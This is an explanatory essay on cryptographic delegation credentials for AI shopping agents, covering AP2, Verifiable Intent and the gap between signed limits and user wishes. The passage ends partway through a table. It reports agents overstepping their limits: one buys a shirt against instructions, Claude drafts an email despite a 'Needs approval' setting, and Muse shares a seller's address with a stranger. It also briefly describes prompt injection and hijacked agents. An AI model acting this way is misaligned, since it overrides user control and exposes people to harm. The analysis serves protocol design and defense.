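# Binding what a user wants to the credentials of an AI agent

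## What a delegation credential proves and what it leaves out

A delegation credential is a signed digital record that an AI agent presents to a shop, bank or web service to show that it acts for a particular person or organisation, and within what limits. That person or organisation is the principal, also called the user if it is an individual. The party that checks the record before allowing an action is the verifier. An AI agent here means a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by operating other software, for example to search, log in to accounts, fill in forms and pay. An agent can order a shirt, whereas a chatbot would suggest one and wait (Luitel, 2026, *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*).

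The documentation for Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft format for delegation credentials in online shopping, gives the example of a user who tells an agent, "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse." The agent may complete the purchase while the user is away. Tennis Warehouse then receives an order from software and needs to know whether a real customer is behind it and whether that customer agreed to a purchase of this kind. A credential can give the shop good evidence of both. The user, however, needs a racket that suits whoever is going to play with it. The credential relates to that need only through a series of translations, most of which are not checked cryptographically.

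### Signatures, hashes and tokens

To make digital signatures, the user's phone or computer first generates a pair of linked keys, which are in effect very long numbers. The private key stays secret on the device, and the public key can go to anyone. To sign a record, the device runs a calculation on the record and the private key and attaches the result. Anybody with the public key can then check the signature with a matching calculation, which succeeds only if the private key produced the signature and nobody has altered the record since. The check fails if a thief changes "$300" to "$3,000" in a signed record. But it succeeds if the agent's software wrote "$3,000" by mistake and the user signed without looking, because it doesn't test whether the contents are sensible.

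A hash is a short string of fixed length that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A record can therefore identify a long document by including its hash. *Checkout Mandate*, part of the specification of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), describes a purchase record that contains a hash of the checkout the merchant has signed. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* requires the merchant to confirm that this hash matches the latest version of the checkout. If someone swaps the racket for a more expensive model after the approval, the hashes differ and the merchant can stop the sale. The check doesn't detect a racket that was wrong from the start, because the checkout hasn't changed.

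Many web services already let one program act for a person through OAuth. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes it as a way for a third-party application to obtain limited access to a service on behalf of the resource's owner. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft revision from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), gives the example of a printing service that needs a customer's pictures from a photo-sharing site. Instead of giving the printing service her password, the customer logs in to a server that the photo site trusts. That server issues the printing service an access token, a string of characters that the printing service presents when it requests the pictures. An earlier IETF draft explains that such tokens represent specific scopes and durations of access. A scope is the set of actions or resources that a credential allows, such as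 reading photos but not deleting them.

Scopes of this kind suit an agent less well than a printing service, which does one thing. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) consider an agent that holds four scopes, for reading, exporting, creating and deleting records, because its organisation wants help with several kinds of work. A request to show last month's records requires only the read scope, yet the agent still holds the other three while it answers. According to Zhu and Wang, static scopes describe what a piece of software may ever do, but not what it should do for the current request.

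A verifiable credential extends the idea from access to claims of any kind. In the *Verifiable Credentials Overview* from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), an issuer such as a university makes statements about a subject, and a holder, here the graduate, keeps the credential and presents it to others. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) has since become a formal standard, according to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*. The data model states that a credential can be verifiable even if its claims are false. A university might sign a certificate with the wrong grade on it, for example, or a user might sign a spending limit they didn't intend. A verifier checks that the credential is authentic and current, then applies its own rules before relying on it.

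Selective disclosure lets the holder of a credential show only part of it. In the usual construction, the issuer signs a list of hashes, one for each claim, with a random value mixed into each so that nobody can guess the claim behind it. The holder reveals only the claims that a given verifier needs, along with their random values, and the verifier recomputes those hashes and looks for them on the signed list. IETF's *SD-JWT VC* (2026) describes a credential format that uses this technique and also lets verifiers demand key binding, a proof that the presenter controls a key to which the credential refers. A thief who copies the credential without the key cannot pass that check. Mastercard's format uses both, so that the shop and the payment network each receive only the claims their role requires. This protects the user's privacy, but the party deciding whether to approve a purchase may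 see very little of the context in which the user asked for it.

### Three tokens for one agent

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) combines these pieces into a general design. The design extends OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth that tells a website who has logged in. Many buttons for signing in to one site with an account from another use it. The user logs in to the OpenID Provider, the company that runs the login, and registers the agent there. The agent's vendor could do this registration automatically in the background. The user then issues a token that authorises the agent to act. A service that deals with the agent can examine three tokens in all.

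The user ID token describes the human user. The OpenID Provider issues and signs it, exactly as in an everyday login.

The agent ID token describes the agent. It may hold only a unique identifier, or it may include documentation of the system, its capabilities and its known limitations. South and colleagues describe this token without saying who signs it. They specify that the agent's owner controls the secret keys, and that outsiders can get information about a registered agent from the OpenID Provider.

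The delegation token is the new element, and the user signs it. It contains references to the other two tokens, for instance their hashes. It also contains any limits on scope and the conditions under which it is valid, such as an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether the user has revoked it. It may also include a short summary of the agent's goal and a link for logging the agent's actions.

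When the agent presents all three tokens to Tennis Warehouse, the shop can confirm with the provider that the user ID token is genuine and that the agent ID token was properly issued. It recomputes the two hashes and compares them with those in the delegation token, which exposes any attempt to attach one user's delegation to another user's agent. It also checks the user's signature and the expiry time, and reads the scope. The shop then has good reason to believe that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for this user, and that the user granted the listed permissions.

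South and colleagues go a little further, writing that the user's signature should ensure that the user "knowingly granted" the agent those privileges. But a signature can prove only that the user's key signed the token. Whether the user knew what was in it depends on what the screen displayed and whether the user read it. South and colleagues concede, when discussing how to turn plain-language instructions into rules, that users may miss subtle errors in the translation. The summary of the goal does not solve this problem either. It is meant to help a service guide the agent to the right part of its site, and the service has no duty to hold the agent to it.

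An agent can also hold a genuine token that does not cover the action it requests. Permission to pay Tennis Warehouse, for example, need not include permission to give the shop the user's date of birth for a loyalty scheme. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether policy and delegation permit it. Surapani and colleagues therefore want services to check authority for each action when the agent calls an outside tool, instead of trusting a broad credential from the start of the session.

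### From preference to purchase

Even an authorisation check on every action would start from the limits in the credential, and those limits come late in a longer sequence. Suppose that the racket is for a ten-year-old who begins lessons on Saturday. Between what the user wants and what the shop ships there are five stages:

1. **Preference.** What the user would choose, or endorse, with a proper understanding of the options: a light junior racket, soft practice balls, delivery by Friday, and no great wish to spend anything near $300.
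2. **Stated intent.** What the user actually said, which is the twelve words of the request. They mention neither the child nor Saturday.
3. **Inferred intent.** What the agent takes the words to mean: perhaps a good adult racket and a can of three balls, with $300 as the limit for everything together.
4. **Signed constraints.** The conditions that a machine can check: the payee is Tennis Warehouse, the total is below $300, the authority lapses after a week.
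5. **Action.** An order for an adult racket at $279 and a can of balls at $6.

In their instructions, people leave out what seems obvious to them and what they have not thought about yet. The agent has to fill these gaps and resolve ambiguities, such as whether a $300 limit covers the racket, the balls or the whole basket, and whether it includes shipping. The constraint format records only what its vocabulary can express. In Mastercard's format, a verifier can enforce the amount and the payee, while colour and size are included only for information. Finally, the agent chooses one of the many purchases that the constraints allow.

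Cryptography is used near the end of this sequence. A valid signature establishes who approved the constraints. A constraint check then tests whether the action meets them, which here means that the payee is Tennis Warehouse and that $285 is below $300. Both checks succeed, even though the child ends up with a racket that is too heavy. Neither check tests whether the constraints match the agent's reading of the request, whether that reading matches the user's words, or whether those words match what the user wanted.

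*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) specifies a way of tying high-risk AI actions to an approved record of intent, and states that its guarantees begin only once a trusted source has produced that record in structured form. If an earlier misreading put the wrong recipient into the record, the system ties the payment to the wrong recipient. It can detect a later change of recipient, but it cannot detect the original mistake unless somebody supplies the missing information through a policy, further evidence or a corrected record. Zhou and Zhang (2026) make a similar point in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, about systems that convert written requirements into executable rules. The rules are correct only if the translation preserves the intended restriction.

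The introduction to Verifiable Intent says little about the difference between what a user wants and what the user delegates. Mastercard describes the problem as one where no party can verify that an agent's actions reflect the user's wishes. By its own description, the format provides evidence that the actions fell within the scope the user delegated. This evidence is useful to merchants who face disputes over unauthorised purchases, but it does not establish that the actions reflected the user's wishes.

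Only the user can check the proposed constraints against their own preferences, because no verifier has direct knowledge of those preferences. The user does this when reading the constraints before signing. At that point, however, the screen shows a shop and a price ceiling but no specific racket. To approve these limits, the user has to judge a whole range of purchases, most of which they have never pictured.

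Engineers can make the problem more tractable by starting from the user's request. Zhu and Wang define intent by the content of the request because the user's mental state can't be observed. They distinguish expressed intent (the request as the user stated it), inferred intent (a program's interpretation of it) and authorised intent (the part of that interpretation that the standing permissions also allow). Their system turns each request into a short-lived certificate that can narrow the agent's standing permissions but never widen them. As long as every action passes through the system's gateway, the agent stays within its standing permissions even if the certificate is wrong. The guarantee that the agent stays within the request is weaker, because it also requires the certificate to represent the request accurately and the system to estimate each tool's effects conservatively.

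Zhu and Wang's experiments support this distinction. In a deterministic comparison using reference certificates, which stand in for a correct translation, a composite indicator of excess tool exposure and unsafe paths fell from 1 to 0. In end-to-end runs with language models, no unsafe action was completed, but the system still accepted unsafe authority at rates between about 9 and 27 per cent, always as drafts that nobody executed. The tasks were mostly synthetic, so these rates may not carry over to real workplaces, but they support Zhu and Wang's diagnosis that the certificate's precision is the main remaining bottleneck.

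### The intent gap

Two sets make the difference between permission and wish exact. Let A be the set of actions that the credential allows, and let W be the set of actions that the user would endorse if well informed about them. A credential that expressed the user's wishes perfectly would have A = W. The intent gap consists of every action on which the two sets disagree. One part of it is A ∖ W, the actions in A but not in W, which are allowed but unwanted. The other part is W ∖ A, the actions that are wanted but forbidden. For the ten-year-old's racket, the possibilities look like this:

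| | The user would endorse it | The user would not endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| **The credential allows it** | A junior racket and practice balls from Tennis Warehouse for $95 | An adult racket and balls from Tennis Warehouse for $285 |
| **The credential forbids it** | The same junior set from another shop, when only that shop can deliver by Friday | An adult racket for $900 |

Breaking the limits is a separate failure. The agent takes an action outside A, such as buying the $900 racket, and a verifier that checks the constraints can catch it without knowing anything about tennis or the user. Better enforcement reduces these breaches, but it doesn't prevent the purchase of the $285 racket, which would pass even a perfect check. A breach can also produce a result the user wants. An agent that goes to the other shop and gets the junior set delivered by Friday has exceeded its authority but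 pleased its user. Zhou and Zhang similarly observe that completing a task successfully does not establish that the agent stayed within its authority.

Some cases are harder to classify. In Luitel's example, the user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 and not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The agent has disobeyed a plain instruction, but the credential allows the purchase, so it counts as unwanted rather than as a breach. The user may have approved the agent's access to the shop weeks before, and the retailer receives a valid access token that still permits checkout. The prohibition never left the agent provider's own system. If the provider had written it into a signed record that the retailer checks, the purchase would have been a breach, and the retailer could have blocked it.

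Tightening the credential cannot by itself close the gap. A smaller set A′ within A contains no more unwanted actions than A, but it also leaves out at least as many wanted ones. Lowering the limit from $300 to $100 excludes the adult racket, but it also excludes a junior set with a bag at $110, which the user would have been glad to have. Reducing both the unwanted actions allowed and the wanted actions excluded requires better information about W. Zhu and Wang met this trade-off in their own system, where a further processing step removed the remaining unsafe authority but substantially reduced useful work.

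Information about W is hard to get. Anyone with the credential can compute whether a proposed purchase lies in A, and the receipt later shows what the agent spent. But W depends on what the user would think, and nobody can list its members. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that nobody can definitively confirm intent later, because the outcome influences what users report once they have seen it. A user's complaint about the heavy racket is surely evidence about that racket, but it is weaker evidence about the other purchases the agent might have made and about what the same user would have said before the parcel arrived.

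Proposals for dealing with the gap fall into four positions. South and colleagues would have the credential enforce only permissions over resources, such as accounts and data, and would treat instructions about the task as guidance. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent and Google's AP2 turn intent into signed constraints that a shop or bank can compare with the purchase. A more ambitious approach binds the conversation to the agent's authority, so that the user's original words remain available as evidence. Luitel's proposal leans this way, since it has the agent provider preserve the request and lets investigators compare it with the rule. Bhatia and Neuman hold that intent can only be estimated, and that a system should report a clear pass or fail on the rules and, separately, a score for how well the action fits what the user wanted, explicitly marked as uncertain.

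## The case for credentials that carry permissions only

A verifier can check an action against the credential's limits but not against the user's wishes, so one response is to use the credential only for what software can check reliably. The credential then lists the accounts, files and tools that the agent may use, and the services involved refuse everything else. The agent works out what the user wants from the conversation, and can ask questions. South and colleagues describe this division of labour in some detail.

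### Tasks and resources

South and colleagues distinguish two ways of limiting an agent. Task scoping specifies which actions or workflows the agent may carry out, which can be as broad as drafting a financial report or as narrow as creating one database entry. Resource scoping specifies which information, tools and other resources the agent may use or modify. For example, an agent drafting a quarterly report might be allowed to read the sales database and write only to the reports folder.

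Limiting what an agent can access also limits which tasks it can do, and limiting its task can affect what it accesses. An agent without access to the payroll files can't write a report on salaries, and a well-designed agent asked only for a sales report has no reason to open those files. But denying access keeps an agent out of the files even if it doesn't behave sensibly, which limiting its task can't do.

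Resource limits are also easy to check by machine because resources are discrete. A company can list its folders, databases and web addresses, group them and attach a rule to each group. Engineers can write these rules in existing formal languages such as XACML. If a rule makes a directory read-only for an agent, the operating system blocks every attempt by the agent to write there, without involving an AI model in the decision. No comparable list of tasks exists. To enforce "draft a financial report", a server would need a list of every operation that drafting might involve, and it would have to recognise when the agent had stopped drafting and started doing something else. South and colleagues acknowledge that resource rules have drawbacks too, since they grow long in large organisations and each new system may need its own version. They still make structured resource limits the foundation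 because these are precise and easy to audit.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, reach a similar conclusion by considering how agents behave. Agents put together new actions as they work, so listing every permitted operation in advance is infeasible. It is more practical to limit what the agent can touch, for instance by letting it edit proposals but not budgets. Organisations usually have such limits for their staff already, so an employee's AI assistant can inherit her rights to open documents without anyone rewriting the rules.

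Ibrahim and Li also require authority to narrow whenever one agent passes part of a job to another. If the user allows the set A₁ and the first agent passes on A₂, then A₂ must lie within A₁, and so on down the chain. The last agent therefore cannot have more access than the user granted, even if an agent in the middle has completely misunderstood the job. A description of what the user wants has no such guarantee and may well become less accurate each time an agent passes it on.

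### Why a plain-language instruction is not enough

South and colleagues reject plain-language instructions as a standalone policy for an agent, although such instructions would be simpler and they think plain language describes tasks better than structured rules do. A user with no technical training can write that the agent may summarize public documents but must not reveal confidential metrics, and a language model can interpret that sentence. But the same words can produce different rules on different occasions. "Sensitive data" and "private emails" cover different material depending on the context, and when two instructions conflict, a model may resolve the conflict inconsistently.

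In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page or an email, and a model that reads it treats the text as an instruction. If the only barrier is the model's interpretation of what the user permitted, text that misleads the model also removes the barrier. A resource limit is enforced outside the model, so a deceived agent can still misuse everything it has access to but can't reach anything else.

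The barrier can also fail without an attacker. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and tested five commercial agents, including Anthropic's Claude chatbot. In Claude, they set the creation of email drafts to "Needs approval". Claude created a draft without asking, and when they asked why, it claimed to have inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced this on at least three occasions in June and July 2026. An unsent draft does little harm, and the inference had some basis, since the test prompt asked for an email. But a user who chooses that setting wants to decide each time, whatever the agent infers.

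Michael and Roesner therefore favour deterministic enforcement, which always gives the same answer to the same request. Twelve of the 21 proposals have it, counting systems that simply ask the user. Ordinary code can have bugs, and none of the 21 comes with a proof that its enforcement is correct.

### The projectAlpha procedure

Few people will ever write a policy in XACML. South and colleagues keep plain language as the way in, and convert it into structured rules before the agent starts work. In their example, a user wants help with the files of one project:

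1. The user writes that the agent may read and write to the directories about "projectAlpha", but may not open the folders with financial material.
2. A language model translates this into a formal policy, either in a general language such as XACML or in the format of the system that holds the files. The policy lists the projectAlpha resources and explicitly denies access to "financials2023".
3. The user reviews the policy, corrects it if necessary and approves it.

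From then on, ordinary software enforces the policy. When the agent requests a file, the server checks the approved rules and either opens it or refuses. The language model interprets the word "financial" once, in advance, and records its interpretation where the user can read it. Two agents can use the same method with each other. If a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for figures, the accounting agent first replies with a structured reading of its permissions, such as read-only access to two columns of a table of transactions. The user or the first agent then approves that reading.

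The interpretation may still be wrong. Suppose the projectAlpha directory contains a salary spreadsheet with an uninformative name. The user would have called it financial, but the model missed it, so the software will reliably let the agent open it. South and colleagues do not measure how often models make such mistakes or how often users notice them, leaving that to future work. Policies also go out of date, which South and colleagues call contextual drift. If a coworker adds a "financials2024" folder inside the project directory next year, a policy that excludes only "financials2023" will not exclude it.

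The user can also give the agent a task, such as tidying up the introduction to a report. South and colleagues treat task instructions as guidance, and no server checks them. The same goes for the goal summary that their delegation token may carry. "Permissions only" therefore refers to what verifiers enforce, and the token may contain more. The boundary between permissions and tasks isn't perfectly sharp, though. One of South and colleagues' use cases is a browsing agent whose credential includes approved websites, permitted actions and a spending limit. The spending limit can be seen as a limit on access to a resource, but it is also a simple constraint on the purchase.

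South and colleagues suggest asking the user about requests that the rules neither allow nor forbid. They warn that frequent prompts lead to "prompt fatigue", where people grant permission without a proper review. *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) describes a similar approach in Meta's personal agent, Muse. Users can let Muse read their email but not send any, and they must approve every purchase. A separate "security agent" compares Muse's actions with the permissions granted. If that checker is a language model, as its name suggests, it is a weaker barrier than the one South and colleagues have in mind.

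### Protecting people other than the user

Michael and Roesner give a reason why even an agent that knew exactly what its user wanted would need permissions, which the argument so far has treated as a substitute for that knowledge. They distinguish permissions from intent alignment, the aim of making an agent's actions adhere to its user's goals and values. Permissions are a mechanism that can serve this aim or others, and sometimes they have to work against what the user wants.

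Michael and Roesner give the example of a customer-service agent, which deals with many people whose goals differ. A caller may say clearly that they want to get into someone else's account, and an agent devoted to the caller's wishes would help. They cite a June 2026 report by the security journalist Brian Krebs that hackers used Meta's AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts. A better understanding of what the hackers wanted would not have protected the accounts' owners.

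Such an agent still needs permissions even if its principal is the company rather than the callers. That is a reasonable way to describe the case, and an agent aligned with the company would try to turn the hackers away. But without permissions, it would have to recognise every trick a caller might use to pass for an account's owner. The same conflict arises when the user is the principal. An employee may sincerely want her assistant to look up a colleague's salary, but her employer decides who may read the file.

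In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) advises that a shared agent's permissions should be consistent with those of the people who will see its output. If a manager asks an agent for salary figures in a chat channel that interns also read, the agent shouldn't post them there, even though the manager wants the figures and is entitled to them. South notes that no popular protocol yet supports agents that serve several people with different levels of access.

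The intent gap includes actions that the user wants but the credential forbids. Some, such as buying the junior racket from the only shop that can deliver by Friday, are forbidden only because a rule is clumsy. Others are forbidden for someone else's sake, and a credential that matched the user's wishes perfectly would be worse because it would allow them.

### Two permitted actions

Resource limits are much less help when the agent has to choose between actions that are all allowed. The agent can buy either the adult racket at $285 or the junior set at $95 from the same shop with the same account. An agent with write access to projectAlpha can correct a report or overwrite it with last month's draft, and the file system permits both. South's white paper similarly distinguishes conventional access management, which establishes who can access which resources, from a further layer of "guardrails",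 which has to govern how an agent uses its access, for instance by masking personal details in a customer database before a model summarises the records. South also lists automatically verifying that an agent's actions stay in line with its goals as an unsolved problem.

A defender of permissions can reply that no credential needs to settle this choice. Employers give assistants a company card with a limit and rely on their judgement for the rest. Let p be the probability that the agent picks an unwanted action from those allowed, and let L be the largest loss that any allowed action can cause. The expected loss per task is at most p × L. The credential limits L, and p depends on the agent's competence. With a $300 limit and one unwanted purchase in fifty, the expected loss is at most $6 per purchase, even if the shop gives no refunds. Many people would accept that loss to avoid spending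 an afternoon comparing rackets. As agents improve, p falls without any change to the credential, the shop or the bank.

I'd accept this for rackets, but the reply assumes quite a lot.

This argument assumes that p reflects honest mistakes, but an attacker who plants instructions can push p towards 1, so L has to be tolerable even if p is 1. The limit must also cover total spending, because fifty purchases of up to $300 can add up to $15,000. L stays small only if the permissions are tight. People want general-purpose agents partly for jobs they haven't planned in detail, and South's white paper concedes that scoping flexible agents in advance conflicts with least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. Asking the user each time avoids the broad grant, but South expects thousands of such requests and that users will approve many of them reflexively.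 Experiments are needed to measure how well agents choose within their permissions.

The reply also works only if the limit covers the kind of loss that occurs. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in September 2026. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse accepted a buyer's offer and gave him Robb's address. The buyer arrived late at night, within a day of Robb handing over the sale, and Muse sent him the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. A cap on the keyboard's price would not have limited this loss. Robb can't make the buyer forget the address, and the buyer, who had never authorised Muse to do anything, bore part of the loss.

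Mediafax's *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*, a Romanian summary of Associated Press reporting, traces the incident to the "always allow" permission Robb had granted for his Marketplace profile. The address was already in the pickup details. Robb had assumed Muse would ask him before accepting offers or sharing personal data.

A defender of permissions could fairly say that grant was too broad, since a separate permission for disclosing the address, with a confirmation each time, would have prevented the visit. But a seller who offers pickup does want the buyer to have the address once they have agreed on a price and a time. Robb needed to restrict when in the sale Muse could share the address, and a permission that covers only access to the address doesn't do that. On another occasion, Mediafax reports, Muse proposed a price $100 below Robb's minimum, an error that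 Meta acknowledged. Because a minimum price is a number, software could have compared it with the offer before Muse sent it.

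## The case for turning intent into signed constraints

Much of what people tell a shopping agent, such as a price ceiling, a shop, a deadline or a particular product, is nearly as easy to check as a minimum price. Another response to the intent gap therefore has the user sign a set of constraints for one task instead of giving the agent standing permission to shop. The shop and the payment companies refuse any purchase that breaks those constraints. Supporters of this approach need only claim that the constraints contain enough of what the user wants for an agent to act on while the user is away.

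Signed constraints reduce the most a user can lose, because that depends on the amount the user chose for this racket rather than, as with a standing permission, on everything the account would allow. Unlike a standing permission, they also reach the companies that can stop a purchase, such as the retailer in Luitel's shirt example.

### From request to receipt in AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) turns this idea into a specification. Its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the core of the 2026 version, defines two mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which card or account, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Each mandate can be open, setting limits for a transaction that nobody has chosen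 yet, or closed, naming one exact transaction.

If the user is there when the cart is ready, they approve the closed mandates themselves. An ordinary online checkout could often do the same job, as AP2 concedes. Open mandates are for users who have left. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how a purchase then proceeds:

1. The user gives the agent a task, and the agent works out what it involves.
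2. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate, and puts its own public key in both.
3. A trusted surface shows the drafts to the user. This is a screen that ordinary software controls, for instance in a phone's wallet app. AP2 doesn't allow a language model to do any of its work.
4. The user approves, typically with a fingerprint or a similar check, and the trusted surface signs both mandates. The Payment Mandate includes a hash of the Checkout Mandate, so nobody can attach the money to a different shopping list.
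5. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout.
6. The agent writes closed mandates for that checkout and signs them with its private key.
7. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the user's card details, tests the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token. The merchant tests the Checkout Mandate and starts the payment. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.
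8. The merchant and the payment processor each return a signed receipt.

The agent signs its own purchases, but its signature authorizes them only because the user has already approved a mandate that contains the matching public key. This key binding makes a stolen mandate useless to anyone without the agent's private key, and the signature on the open mandate prevents the agent from changing the limits.

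Verifiers receive the open mandate together with the closed one. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a verifier to first check the signatures that link the two. The verifier then confirms that the closed mandate repeats every value fixed in the open mandate and satisfies every constraint. The agent can hide list entries that a verifier doesn't need. If the user allowed five shops, for example, the agent can show Tennis Warehouse only its own name. Hiding entries doesn't help a dishonest agent, because each entry is something the user permits, and a shorter list therefore allows less. A list of merchants with no visible entries fails the check.

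A constraint also counts as failed if the verifier's software doesn't recognise it. Suppose a developer invents a constraint for the maximum weight of a racket, and a user signs a mandate that includes it. If shops with older software skipped the unfamiliar rule, they would sell the agent a heavy racket and the user would believe that the rule had applied. Under AP2, such a shop returns an error instead and can ask the user to approve the exact cart. An unusual constraint therefore stops the agent from buying anything unattended until merchants support it. As a result, developers will tend to rely on the few types that every shop supports, even when the user's request includes other conditions.

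The receipt records whether the verifier accepted or rejected the mandate and includes a hash of the mandate. In a dispute, anyone with the documents can establish which limits the user approved and which purchase the agent made under them. AP2 leaves it to others to decide how to handle disputes and who pays.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model involved, including the user's own agent, as a potential attacker. If a manipulated agent picks a bad product, they argue, the constraints still limit the worst outcome. This holds for a single payment but is less certain over a whole task, because a manipulated agent could try to close the same $300 mandate twice, for two different carts. AP2 forbids the agent to try again until a receipt has rejected the first attempt, but the agent that must follow this rule may itself be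 compromised. The documentation therefore suggests that ordinary code, rather than the model, should control the signing key. Payment companies may also reject overlapping mandates, although AP2 doesn't require them to. For repeated purchases, a separate budget constraint limits the running total, which the verifier must track.

The phrase "user-signed" also covers two arrangements. In one, an issuer that the verifier trusts gives the user a digital credential, and the user's device signs the mandate with a key linked to it. In the other, the company that provides the agent shows the approval screen and signs the mandate with its own key, so the merchant relies on that company's claim that the user approved. This is simpler to set up, but every merchant has to decide which agent companies to trust, and one company supplies the agent, the screen and the signature. AP2 requires the company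 to prevent the agent from accessing the signing key.

### The agent drafts what the user approves

All of these checks begin after the agent has decided what the request means. Under AP2, the agent assembles the mandates "after it has determined what task the user wishes it to perform", and how it determines the task is outside the specification. This is reasonable, since the designers of a payment protocol can hardly prescribe how every company's model should interpret a sentence. But it means that two agents can turn the same sentence into different mandates and both comply fully with AP2.

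Before the user leaves, the agent must repeat back its interpretation of what to buy, and the user must confirm it. The user can correct a misreading only if it shows in what the agent repeats. Even then, the mandate can leave out much of what the user asked for. In one of AP2's own examples, a user wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. An existing constraint covers the amount, but AP2 has none for distance from a stage. The agent could list the product numbers of tickets in the front blocks, if the seller has published them. Alternatively, developers could define a new constraint type, for which AP2 requires a unique name, a data format and an exact procedure for testing it. It is much easier to imagine such a procedure for row numbers than for whether a ten-year-old will enjoy using a racket.

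If the agent does neither, the user's wish to be near the stage stays in the conversation, and no verifier sees it. AP2's first version had a field for describing the request in natural language, but the current mandates don't.

The user also depends on the screen to show what the mandate contains. In a sample request in AP2, the agent sends the trusted surface the mandates to sign and, separately, the text for the confirmation screen, which offers an adult Holland Lop rabbit for $150. The two match in the sample, but a compromised agent could describe an innocent purchase in the text and put a different one in the mandates. The trusted surface therefore has to generate its display from the mandates or at least check the text against them. AP2 makes it responsible for displaying the contents of the mandates, and an implementation that only printed the agent's text would defeat the purpose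 of having a trusted surface.

### The layers of Verifiable Intent

Mastercard published Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, on 5 March 2026. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, presents it as a way for people to know that an agent is doing exactly what they asked and nothing more. He describes a tamper-resistant record that the consumer, the merchant and the card issuer can all rely on.

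Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) builds this record from up to three layers of credentials. Each layer that delegates authority names the key that must sign the next one.

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider | Identity details, the last four digits of the card, the user's device key | About a year |
| 2, immediate mode | The user's device | The final cart and payment | About 15 minutes |
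| 2, autonomous mode | The user's device | Constraints on the cart and payment, and the agent's key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, autonomous mode only | The agent | The final cart and payment | About 5 minutes |

In immediate mode, the user approves exact values, such as three tennis balls for $5.99, and the agent only forwards the result. The second layer doesn't name an agent's key, so the agent has no authority to choose anything. In autonomous mode, the user signs limits and the agent chooses within them, as in the racket request. The agent splits the third layer in two, sending the payment details to the card network and the cart to the merchant. Both halves contain the same hash of the checkout, so an investigator can match them later even though the network never received the cart.

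A long lifetime lets an agent wait for a price to fall, but it also gives the user's circumstances time to change. If the ten-year-old borrows a racket on Friday, a 30-day authority to buy one remains valid unless somebody withdraws it. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish, and the open mandates in its documentation last one hour.

A related limitation is that Verifiable Intent's constraints cover only what the agent may buy and how it may pay. Borthwick's draft for the IETF would add constraints on conditions outside the transaction at the moment the agent acts, such as whether the account has enough money. A condition such as "only if the child still needs a racket" would also lie outside the transaction, but a verifier could test it only if the family recorded the answer somewhere that software could read.

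Fourez gives buying "a specific item in the right size" as an example of what a consumer might ask an agent to do. Mastercard treats size, brand and product name as descriptive fields, which verifiers don't enforce. But it also lets users limit the permitted line items, and shops often give each size of a product its own number, so this limit can enforce size too. In one of AP2's sample mandates, the number for a gold sneaker includes the women's size 9, so a shop that matches the number also checks the size. Whether a preference is enforceable can therefore depend more on how the shop organises its catalogue than on the kind of preference.

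### Work at the FIDO Alliance

In April 2026, Google and Mastercard contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body known for developing passkeys. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer for policy and coordination and Verifiable Intent as the layer for evidence. AP2 covers how agents, merchants and payment companies pass a user's authorisation between them, while Verifiable Intent covers how they record it so that others, such as a card issuer, can check it without relying on a private log.

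Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* reports that FIDO's Payments Technical Working Group, which has chairs from Mastercard and Visa, will review and develop both contributions. A second group, on how users delegate actions to agents in general, has chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. Both specifications were at an early stage when they entered this process. AP2 was at version 0.2, and the 20 April 2026 copy of Verifiable Intent is still labelled a draft, version 0.1.

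Kaushik warns that without coordination, protocols will diverge in how they represent consent and constraints. Because a constraint fails when a shop doesn't recognize it, a mandate written in one company's vocabulary would be useless at a shop that understands only another's. Agents could avoid these failures by dropping the unfamiliar constraints, but the mandate would then grant more authority than the user intended. A common vocabulary would let users sign more detailed limits and still shop in most places.

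### The racket request, encoded and tested

The user's request was "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse." An agent could encode it with AP2's constraints like this:

| Source | Constraint | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "from Tennis Warehouse" | Allowed merchants, in the Checkout Mandate | Tennis Warehouse |
| "from Tennis Warehouse" | Allowed payees, in the Payment Mandate | Tennis Warehouse |
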